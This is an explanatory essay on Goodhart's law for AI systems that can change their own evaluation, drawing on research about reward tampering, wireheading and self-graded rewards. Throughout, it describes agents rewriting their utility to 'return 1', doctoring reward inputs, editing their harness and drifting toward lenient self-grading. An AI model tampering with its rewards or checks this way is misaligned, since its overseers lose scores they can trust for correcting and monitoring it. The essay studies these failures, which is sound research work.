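# Goodhart's law when a system modifies its own evaluation function

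## Measures, rewards and systems that can change themselves

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a poor guide to the thing it measures once somebody starts optimising it. The law comes from economics, and people now apply it to school tests, hospital targets and the training of artificial intelligence. In most of these cases, the people being measured can work around the measure but cannot rewrite it. A computer program that learns from a score, and can also change the code or data behind it, can make the score high for everything, and the score then carries no information. Unlike the ordinary law, this special case raises the question of whether a score produced inside a system can keep carrying information about anything outside it.

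The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they began to target a measure of the money supply that had tracked national income closely. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Goodhart commented that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned web text that appears to be Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, adds that the oil shock and the property bust of those years would have disturbed any statistic, but the breakdown looked worst for the measures that central banks had targeted. It also calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited observation behind it.

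Most people know the law from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities, in which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's version is less catchy but more useful, because it specifies that the correlation between the measure and whatever it stood for breaks down.

A school wants its pupils to learn, but learning is hard to observe, so it relies on test scores. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls what the school wants the goal, G, and what it acts on the proxy, M. Each assigns a number to every possible state of affairs, and the difference between them is the discrepancy, ξ, so that M = G + ξ. While nobody is trying to raise M, a high score is decent evidence of learning. Once somebody is, part of any rise comes from ξ. For example, a teacher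 who drills exam technique may raise scores a good deal and learning hardly at all. The paper sorts such failures into four variants. In one of its examples, a teacher simply changes the grades, which is the human equivalent of a system modifying its own evaluation. The pupils know no more than before, but M has risen and is now useless for finding out who learned anything, or less useful if the teacher changed only some of the grades.

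The model in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) suggests that it matters a lot whether people can change the formula used to evaluate them. A statistician fits a prediction formula to honest data and publishes it. New people, such as loan applicants, then inflate whichever of their characteristics the formula favours, at some cost to themselves. In the simplest version, the cost grows with the square of the inflation, and every applicant's prediction is too high by the same amount, which is the sum of the formula's squared coefficients divided by a cost parameter. A statistician who knows the costs can subtract that amount from each prediction and recover what honest data would have given, so the measure still separates good risks from bad ones. If an applicant could replace the formula with one that approves every loan, this correction would no longer work.

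### Rewards, policies and discounting

The vocabulary for the machine case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The program, called the agent, takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and often a number called the reward. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on the history of actions and observations. A utility function is a more general way of scoring that assigns a number to this history, and the number need not come from the environment. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) use utilities between 0 and 1 and treat reinforcement learning as the special case where utility equals the latest reward.

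In this report, an "evaluation function" is anything that turns outcomes into the scores that determine what a system chooses, what it learns or whether it survives selection. Examples include reward functions, utility functions, a language model that grades another model's answers, and a script that counts how many tests a piece of software passes.

An agent that plans ahead also needs an exchange rate between score now and score later. This is the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the expected value of

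u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where u₁ is the utility at the first step, u₂ at the next, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a point today counts in full, a point tomorrow counts 0.9 and a point the day after 0.81. A γ close to 1 makes for a patient agent. Since no single step can bring more than 1, no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which for γ = 0.9 is 10. That ceiling matters later on. An agent whose evaluation function always returns 1 reaches it without doing anything in particular.

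The reward an agent receives is also not always the one its designer intended. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer wants done, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. In Goodhart's terms, the intended reward is the goal and the observed reward is the proxy. They call the system that produces the observed reward the reward process. It typically consists of a program that computes the reward and the sensors or data feeds that supply its input, and it may also include a channel through which people update the program. All of these parts are in the same world as the agent.

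### A program that can reach its own code

Traditional theories of rational action leave out the possibility that an agent's actions could change the agent itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this kind of agent to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but never has to worry that a move in the game will rewire their brain. A real program is a file on a computer, so actions that affect the world can, in principle, affect the file.

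A system can modify itself in undramatic ways. The 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues counts both a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer as self-modification, since both end up with a different policy from the one they started with. A system can also change code through actions that seem unrelated to it. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues gives the example of a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves inside the game.

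Self-improving agents can change how they are scored without exploiting a bug, because they rewrite their own harness, the code around a language model that runs it, gives it tools, scores its results and keeps records. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains why tampering with the harness is worse than cheating once on a test. The system keeps the modified parts and later versions inherit them, so a breach of integrity in one round can become the starting point of the next.

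The 2016 paper defines self-modification by dividing every action into two parts. One is a move in the world, and the other is a choice of the policy, or of the utility function, that the agent will use from the next step on. Choosing the one already in place counts as no modification. Ordinary learning does not count either, even though a program that has learned something behaves differently afterwards. A policy in this sense is a rule that takes the whole history into account, so a program that plays the Sicilian Defence after losing with every other defence can be following the same rule throughout. Self-modification replaces that rule, either directly or by changing the utility function, which makes later versions of the agent pursue something else.

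The definition lets the agent make any modification at any time, and Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which of its actions cause modifications. That assumption is sensible for a worst case, but it doesn't help estimate how likely a given real program is to make such a modification by accident.

### The chess agent

In the paper's running example, a designer sets a generally intelligent agent to play chess through a text interface. The agent submits strings such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The agent's utility function is initially this reward. The designer expects the agent to look for good moves.

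However, the interface has a bug and accepts some commands as well as moves. One command replaces the agent's utility function with a program that consists only of "return 1". Every position then scores 1, whether the agent delivers checkmate, is checkmated or types gibberish, so the discounted total is always at its maximum. An evaluation function that gives every outcome the same score is called a trivial objective.

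The chess program still sends accurate rewards, but the agent has stopped using them. Someone who read only the agent's own scores would see a perfect record, and would have to check the interface's log to find that the agent was losing every game. This is why Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the utility function it started with, assuming that this function captures what the designer wanted.

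The example shows that the command is available and produces a perfect score, but not that an agent would issue it. That depends on whether the agent judges the future by its current evaluation function or by the one it will have then. The formal model also leaves out other people, including anyone who could restore the old function. Preventing that would be the modified agent's only remaining concern.

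### Three routes to an empty score

The chess agent makes a function change, which is an edit to the evaluation function itself. Such an edit doesn't have to exploit a bug in a game. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues describes a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes its own update, which keeps the reward always at its maximum.

Even if the designer puts the utility function where the agent cannot change it, the agent may still be able to alter the chess program so that it reports a win after every move. This is input tampering. The evaluation function still works as written and passes on the reported reward, but, as with function change, the score no longer measures how well the agent plays. In the school example, function change would be a new marking scheme that accepts any answer, and input tampering would be swapping the answer sheets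 before they reach the examiner.

Ordinary training can also change a system's evaluation function, without any break-in. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts. With a self-judged reward, one model both writes answers and grades them, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the grades. Better answers raise the grades, but so does more lenient grading, and because the same parameters produce both the answers and the grades, an adjustment can do either, or some of each. Similarly, a chess network that picks moves, rates the resulting positions and learns only from its own ratings might become a strong player, or it might come to rate every position as won. No person or part of the program has to choose the inflated ratings. They can be a side effect of training the network to pick moves, which also changes how it rates positions.

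All three differ from what people usually mean by reward hacking, where the evaluation function stays fixed and the system exploits it. If the designer of the chess agent had given a small reward for each legal move, an agent might have shuffled a rook back and forth indefinitely. That reward function would be bad, but it would still depend on what happened on the board, and the designer could read the log, see the mistake and write a better one. The remedy is different when the system can interfere with the measurement. A more careful chess reward would not have prevented "return 1". *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that exploitation of a badly specified reward requires a better specification, whereas interference with the measurement requires an architecture in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot come to control them.

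This border is not always clear. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that never changes the evaluator's code but produces work that is increasingly hard to assess, so the same evaluator catches less. Checking more can help when the evaluation is fixed, but it may be self-defeating against such an agent if the agent degrades the evaluation faster than the designer extends it. The paper presents this as a conjecture. If it is correct, a system can weaken an evaluation without editing it or falsifying its inputs.

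Terminology is a further problem, and "wireheading" is the least consistently used term. It alludes to a 1954 experiment in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button to stimulate it, and neglected to eat and sleep. Writers agree that wireheading means getting reward by interfering with how it is produced, but they disagree about which interference counts. Demski and Garrabrant use the word for taking control of the reward signal, as when an agent seizes the button that its programmers press to reward it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* applies it to any manipulation of the measurement process and classes it as a subset of reward hacking. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues instead uses "reward tampering", and explicitly excludes gaming a fixed function. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement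 Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) sidestep this disagreement and describe an agent that short-circuits its reward signal as "a rather extreme instance of Goodhart's law".

The 2016 paper's terminology is the most likely to confuse readers. It uses "wireheading" only for subverting the evidence or reward that comes from the environment, and does not count this as self-modification. By that definition, the chess agent that doctors the chess program is wireheading, but the one that types the command is not. The distinction matters because the paper proves that a certain kind of agent will not make the edit to "return 1", and the proof does not cover doctoring the chess program.

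## When an evaluation can no longer tell better from worse

The chess agent that types "return 1" has a perfect record, but the record is worthless because the agent's new evaluation function gives checkmate and gibberish the same score. The function has no discriminative power, which is the degree to which an evaluation gives different scores to outcomes that differ in true worth. Inflating scores doesn't necessarily remove this power. If a teacher gives every pupil ten extra points, the scores still show which pupils did best.

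An evaluation's discriminative power is the fraction of pairs of unequal worth to which it gives different scores, when the pairs are drawn at random from the outcomes the system actually produces. It is 1 for an evaluation that separates every such pair and 0 for a trivial objective. It depends on the outcomes as well as the evaluation, since an arithmetic test that separates seven-year-olds very well would give accountants full marks. It also doesn't take into account which outcome scores higher, so a judge that always gave the worse outcome the higher score would have a discriminative power of 1.

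### Only differences count

A utility function guides choice only through the differences in utility between outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. The expected utility is therefore 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it. Adding 100 to the utility of every outcome raises these to 105 and 104, so taking the umbrella is still better by 1. More generally, replacing each utility U with xU + y never changes the decision, as long as x is greater than zero.

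An objective is trivial when x equals zero. Every outcome is then worth y, so both acts are also worth y. Under expected utility theory, any act that ties for the highest value is optimal, so every act is optimal here and the agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties.

A changed evaluation can rank outcomes in the same order and still lead to different decisions under uncertainty. In a variant of the umbrella example, carrying the umbrella is worth 4, getting wet 2 and walking dry without it 8. The ranking is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4. An evaluation that shrinks some differences more than others can therefore change what an agent does without creating any ties. Adding a constant can also change decisions if it applies to each step rather than to each outcome. For example, an extra 0.2 per move gives a chess agent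 a reason to prolong the game.

### Inflation and saturation

Information theory gives a second way to measure the loss. The entropy of a score, H(M), is the average number of bits that someone learns by finding out what the score is. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possible scores, where p is the probability of each. The mutual information between the score and true worth, I(M; G), is the average number of bits that the score provides about worth. It cannot exceed the score's entropy:

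I(M; G) ≤ H(M).

A function that always returns 1 does so with probability 1. Because the logarithm of 1 is 0, its output has zero entropy and therefore carries no information about anything.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of four answers, worth 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and a judge scores each at exactly its worth. The judge then becomes more lenient. The table shows three ways this could happen when scores are capped at 1.

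| Change to the judge | Scores | Scores minus their average | Pairs separated | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.25, −0.05, +0.05, +0.25 | 6 of 6 | 2 bits |
| Adds 0.2 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1 | −0.25, −0.05, +0.05, +0.25 | 6 of 6 | 2 bits |
| Adds 0.5, capped at 1 | 0.8, 1, 1, 1 | −0.15, +0.05, +0.05, +0.05 | 3 of 6 | 0.81 bits |
| Always gives 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 6 | 0 bits |

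Adding 0.2 to all four scores does no harm, but adding 0.5 pushes three of them to the cap of 1, so only the worst answer still stands out. Its score of 0.8 appears a quarter of the time and provides 2 bits of information. A score of 1 appears the rest of the time and provides about 0.42 bits, so the average is 0.81 bits. Inflation does harm only through saturation, when different answers reach the top of the scale and receive the same score.

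The evaluation becomes less useful well before every answer gets the same score. The answer worth 0.5 scored below average with the original judge, but with the capped judge it scores above average and ties with the best answer. Picking at random among the top scorers now yields an answer worth 0.63 on average. Picking the top scorer with the original judge would yield the answer worth 0.8, and picking at random from all the answers would yield 0.55 on average. The average score has still risen from 0.55 to 0.95, which looks like progress.

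### Scores computed from the inside

A further limit applies to a score that a system works out for itself. Let W be the state of the world, S the system's internal state, including its parameters and everything it has observed, and M the score. If the system computes M from S alone, perhaps with the help of random numbers, then

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; S).

This is the data processing inequality. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof, which splits the information that S and M together carry about W in two ways:

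I(W; S, M) = I(W; S) + I(W; M | S) = I(W; M) + I(W; S | M).

The vertical bar means "given". Someone who already has S learns nothing more about the world from M, so I(W; M | S) is zero. Therefore, I(W; M) equals I(W; S) minus I(W; S | M). The subtracted term is the information about the world that is in the system's state but missing from its score.

Li and colleagues apply the inequality to a model that trains repeatedly on its own output. Each state comes from the one before, so the model's information about its task cannot increase. An outside signal E, such as the result of running the model's code, raises the limit by I(W; E | S), the information in E that the model did not already have. They also count a judge that never changes as an outside signal, which is too generous if the judge is a frozen copy of the model. Such a copy can stop standards from drifting and restore something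 that later versions have lost, but it contains only information that the original model already had.

However, the inequality sets only an upper limit, which may be high. A language model's parameters hold a great deal of information about the world, and a self-computed score can help the model use it. This is consistent with *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which found that rewards based on a model's confidence or agreement with itself improved performance at first, before performance collapsed.

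Mutual information also doesn't account for the work needed to extract information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength from the rules of its games, without human data. In strict information terms, it learned almost nothing, because its play follows from short rules and a short learning algorithm. Yet computation can clearly make a system much more capable without new data. AlphaZero doesn't show that a system can safely supply its own evaluation, however, because the rules determine who won each game and the program cannot change them.

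### What choice, training and monitoring lose

A system uses scores to choose between options, a training process uses them to adjust the system, and the designer uses them to check how well the system is doing. Equal scores cause a different problem for each use.

A system that chooses by score gains nothing from having several options if they all get the same score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, imagines four answers of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge ties them all, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. Ties are common in practice. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values and gave equal scores in about two-thirds of comparisons. Choosing the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random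 choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

Much of the missing information was still in the judge. When Landesberg instead showed it pairs of answers and asked which was better, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The gains were less consistent in tests with four candidates. The chess agent is an extreme case of the same problem. It may still have an accurate model of the board, including that it is in checkmate, but none of this affects its scores.

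Training loses its direction. A widely used method for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to each prompt and converts each answer's reward r into an "advantage":

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Some versions, such as the one in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, omit the division, so their advantages are the "minus their average" column in the table above. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, and the group provides no signal. *ExTra* (2026) proves this for whatever value the rewards share, so the model learns no more from a group of perfect scores than from a group of zeros. The only term that can remain is an optional penalty for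 drifting from a reference copy of the model.

Such groups, known as zero-variance groups, are common. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) reports that a small language model, given eight attempts at each of 37,970 maths problems before training, got either all eight right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of the problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of n answers has zero variance with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. For eight answers, this is less than 1% when p is 0.5, but 43% when p is 0.9 and 92% when p is 0.99, so the signal fades as the model masters its material. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a training run in which the share of steps with zero-variance groups rose from 53.6% in the early stage to 61.8% in the late stage.

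Both studies based rewards on checks against correct answers, so the evaluation was sound. The model found some problems too easy and others too hard. But a judge that approves of everything would also produce zero advantages, so you can't tell from a zero advantage alone whether the model has mastered a problem or the judge is corrupted.

This also limits a self-grading model's drift towards leniency, because once all its answers get full marks, the reward no longer favours any change. The penalty for moving away from the reference copy still applies, though. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* examined 190 maths problems that a model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts, and found that the penalty dominated the updates. If the reference copy graded more strictly, the penalty might restore some differences between scores, and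 the reward would then favour leniency again. The model could therefore stay just short of giving every answer full marks.

Scores that are nearly equal can also slow training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the time a model needs to improve by a given amount. The bound grows as the variance of the rewards for the model's likely answers shrinks, and it doubles when the variance falls to an eighth. They tested this with a reward that ranked every pair of answers correctly but whose scores they had squeezed together. A language model trained on it improved more slowly, by the true reward, than models trained on rewards that ranked only 59% to 66% of its answer pairs correctly. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, enlarges small differences, but it enlarges any noise in them just as much and cannot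 separate exact ties.

The designer can no longer tell whether the system is learning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models on just eight maths problems each. A Llama model came within 1% of its maximum training reward after 55 steps, while a Qwen model with extra mathematical training took 302 steps. When each reached that level, the Llama model had gained 10.8 points on a separate maths test and the Qwen model had gained 29.7. A designer who saw only the training rewards would probably have preferred the Llama model because its reward rose faster, but it achieved this largely by memorising the problems.

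An evaluation can also saturate at the bottom of its scale. When Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge on its own verdicts, it came to reject nearly every answer, even though the answers stayed the same and its individual criticisms still looked plausible.

One useful warning sign is the share of prompts whose answers receive at least two different scores. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines this share as a measure of usable reward variation, and the designer can calculate it without knowing any correct answers. Overall agreement with reference scores is a less reliable check. In Landesberg's main test, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all answers but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts generally got better answers.

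### Constant scores and misleading scores

A useful evaluation needs high discriminative power, but that isn't sufficient, because scores can vary widely and still track the wrong thing. Suppose the judge in the four-answer example reverses its ranking, so that the answers worth 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 score 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The scores still separate all six pairs and carry 2 bits, but training now favours the worst answer.

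Razin and colleagues distinguish accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, from variance. One public reward model they tested had the highest variance for every language model they started from, and training on it raised its own score the most. The true reward did not rise correspondingly because the reward model was inaccurate. In ordinary Goodhart failures, the proxy likewise usually keeps varying while its correlation with the goal weakens under selection. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes a case in which the goal keeps rising despite this weakening.

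A constant score is much easier to detect than a misleading one, since anyone with access to the scores can see that they are all the same. Misleading scores can vary, and their average may rise steadily. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* warns that when one family of models supplies the proposals, the targets and the judgments, a good score may reflect growing agreement within the family rather than growing competence. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from outside the family.

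With a few answers of known worth, a designer could discover that the upside-down judge ranks answers in reverse, and fix it by reversing its scores. The designer would have to replace a judge that always returns 1, because no outside evidence could make its scores usable.

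## Where changing the measure fits among the variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In their model, a regulator wants a high G but can only act on M. In the simplest case, the regulator accepts every state in which M exceeds a threshold. Replacing an evaluation function with "return 1" has something in common with three of the four variants. It matters which one fits best, because the variants have different remedies, and the main theorems about Goodhart's law assume a measure that nobody can change.

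### The four variants

In the regressional variant, the discrepancy is random noise. A school that gives a prize for the highest exam mark will usually pick a pupil who is good at the subject and was also lucky with the questions, so the mark overstates the pupil's ability. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for independent, normally distributed goals and noise. On average, each extra point of M brings

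Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

points of G. If the goal has a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1, this is 0.8 of a point. Any inexact measure has this problem, but it is a mild one, since a higher mark still means a better pupil on average.

In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it can handle, so its highest readings understate the likely damage. Gao and colleagues think this variant explains most of the decline they observed in language models. They trained small reward models to imitate a large one, which stood in for human judgment, and then optimised a language model against the small models. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. This could happen if, for example, longer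 answers were always better in the training data and the small model kept rewarding length after it stopped helping.

Both variants can occur when the regulator only selects among existing states. The causal variant requires an intervention. For example, a regulator might use a model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, but many windmills can slow the wind enough to make the model wrong.

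The adversarial variant involves another party whose goals differ from the regulator's. The standard example is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant also place Campbell's law here. The law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures".

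Their model of Campbell's law shows that an agent can exploit a measure without changing it. Suppose an employer scores candidates on ability plus polish, and a recruitment agency wants to place its friends. The agency puts forward polished friends and unpolished strangers. The employer's formula is unchanged and every score is accurate, but the highest scorers tend to be polished, so the employer picks mostly friends, even if friends are no more common than strangers on the list.

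### Setting the measure directly

The closest match to a function change is a causal case that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. The regulator sets the metric to some value and changes nothing else, as when a teacher alters grades, so it doesn't matter how the metric and the goal were related before. A more accurate measure would help against the regressional and extremal variants, but it cannot prevent this failure, because grades from a perfect exam are as easy to alter as grades from a poor one. The failure also doesn't require the teacher to be mistaken or uncertain about anything.

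Changing the evaluation function goes further than altering grades because it sets M for every possible outcome, including future ones. A teacher who alters this year's grades has to do it again next year, unless they replace the marking scheme with one that accepts any answer.

### How a fixed measure behaves under pressure

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study what happens to the goal G as options are selected more and more strictly for high M. For most of the paper, they assume that the discrepancy between M and G is independent of G. The result depends on the tails of the distributions of G and the discrepancy, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

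Suppose the goal G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution. Raising the selection threshold on M increases the average goal value at first, but has no further effect once the threshold is above 1. This is because the exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning that however large the discrepancy already is, the expected further amount is the same. The options that pass a threshold above 1 therefore exceed it by the same amount on average, whatever their goal value, and M carries no information about G among them.

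Selection can do harm if the discrepancy follows a power law, which makes extreme values much more common. The higher a threshold is, the further a power-law quantity that passes it is expected to exceed it. An option with a low G needs a larger discrepancy to reach the threshold on M, so it tends to overshoot by more. Among the options that pass, the highest scores therefore tend to go to the worse ones, and the correlation between M and G becomes negative. As the threshold rises, the average G of the selected options first increases, then falls sharply and ends up where it would have been without selection. However, if G also follows a power law and has the heavier tail, M remains an excellent guide to G.

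El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when the discrepancy has a heavy tail. With a correlation of 0.9 between M and G, keeping less than about the top half of the options can be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence and distinguish four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens as the threshold on M rises |
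|---|---|
| No Goodhart | M stays positively correlated with G, and the average goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation approaches zero, but the average goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The average goal approaches its minimum |

The 2024 paper uses "weak" for a correlation near zero and "strong" for a negative one. The power-law example above is therefore strong in that paper's terms but weak by the table's definitions, because the average goal falls back to its starting point but not below it.

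The benign outcome is the least intuitive. It occurs, for example, when G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variances of 4 and 1. For a high threshold m, Majka and El-Mhamdi's formulas give

average G ≈ 0.8m and correlation between G and M ≈ 4.5/m.

Without selection, the correlation is 0.89. At a threshold of 20, the average goal value is about 16 and the correlation is about 0.2. At a threshold of 40, the average goal value is about 32 and the correlation is about 0.1.

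The correlation falls because the survivors have very similar scores. Their values of M cluster just above the threshold m, with a standard deviation of about 5/m. Each extra point of M still predicts 0.8 more points of G on average, so differences in M account for a standard deviation of about 4/m in G. G also varies for reasons unrelated to M, with a standard deviation of about 0.89 however high the threshold is. The correlation is therefore roughly 4/m divided by 0.89, or 4.5/m. It falls very slowly as selection becomes stricter, since fewer than one option in a billion billion would pass even a threshold of 20.

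Outcomes can be much worse when the goal and the discrepancy are dependent. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large discrepancies occur mostly where the goal is low, so the average goal falls towards zero as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average goal falls without limit, even though the discrepancy averages zero at every level of the goal.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, point out that these results hold only for particular distributions, and that developers who cannot write down the true goal cannot know which case applies to them. Maier et al. still consider the strong outcome a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy leaves many aspects of the goal unconstrained. That is a reason for caution, but if the tails cannot be measured, nobody can confirm that this outcome is the likely one.

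### When the system chooses the discrepancy

All these theorems treat M as fixed. Each option has one score, and optimisation affects only which options survive. A system that can change its evaluation function also chooses the discrepancy. It can set

ξ = 1 − G, so that M = G + ξ = 1

for every option. It doesn't need to know G to do this. It only has to replace the code with "return 1", and the discrepancy becomes whatever makes up the difference.

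The theorems then no longer apply. A threshold below 1 keeps every option, and a higher one keeps none. The correlation is the covariance of M and G divided by the product of their standard deviations. Since M never varies, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Majka and El-Mhamdi's general formula for the average goal in the normal case fails in the same way. It is

average G ≈ m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

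where a and b are the variances of G and ξ, and c is their covariance. If ξ exactly cancels the variation in a goal with a variance of 4, then a and b are 4 and c is −4, so the formula also gives zero divided by zero.

The correlation may not reveal that the system is approaching this point. Suppose the system makes only part of the change and sets ξ = k(1 − G), with k between 0 and 1. Then M = (1 − k)G + k. With k at 0.99, options worth between 0 and 1 get scores between 0.99 and 1. The scores are still in the right order, and their correlation with G is exactly 1, as it is for every k below 1. The correlation becomes undefined when k reaches 1. In practice, rounding would destroy the information earlier. If the system reported scores to two decimal places, the only scores left at k = 0.99 would be 0.99 and 1.00.

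A system can also affect its own evaluation in a less extreme way, by changing the person whose satisfaction the measure is supposed to predict while the formula stays the same. In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a recommendation algorithm shows content to a user, whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The measure used to choose between algorithms underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidates, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the candidate with the highest measured score achieved only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate.

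The paper acknowledges that its theorems don't strictly cover algorithms that change their environment, because the discrepancy then probably depends on the goal. Maier and colleagues describe the general problem as an objective that shifts with the system's own parameters, so the landscape changes while the optimiser explores it. They leave it out of their main argument because they consider research on it too preliminary.

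### Safe from hacking, and useless

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy could lower the true reward. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy would raise the expected total of one and lower that of the other, and unhackable if no such change exists. They call a reward function trivial if its expected total is the same for every policy.

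One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the owner's values and the proxy form an unhackable pair. Skipping a room that counts lowers the proxy score by at least 1, and cleaning the kitchen instead adds at most 1 to the owner's total, so that total can't rise. If the proxy counted only the attic, the pair would be hackable, because cleaning the attic alone would score higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms.

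If the robot is allowed to act at random, even the two-room proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time scores 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner. The policy with the higher proxy score is therefore worse for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a system can use any policy, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is trivial or both rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case.

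The proof is short for policies that can remember what has happened. If neither reward is trivial and the pair is unhackable, one policy is best by both rewards and another is worst by both. A weighted coin toss at the start can decide which of the two to follow, and for any other policy, some weight gives the same total on a given reward. Suppose a policy's total matched a 60% chance of following the best policy on one reward but a 40% chance on the other. Switching from that policy to a 50% chance would lower the first total and raise the second, so the pair would be hackable. The same weight must therefore match a policy's total on both rewards, which means that the rewards rank all policies identically.

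Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't help. If the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, however, there is always a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but ranks the policies differently, as long as the policies don't all behave the same.

A constant reward is unhackable whatever the true reward is, because no change of policy can raise it. For the same reason, it cannot guide the choice of policy. A designer who checked only for hackability would approve a function that always returns 1, so designers must also check that the reward distinguishes between policies.

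*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition of hackability canonical but particularly strict, and Skalse and colleagues agree that it may be too strict. One pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never find them. The theorem therefore gives little indication of how often hacking will happen.

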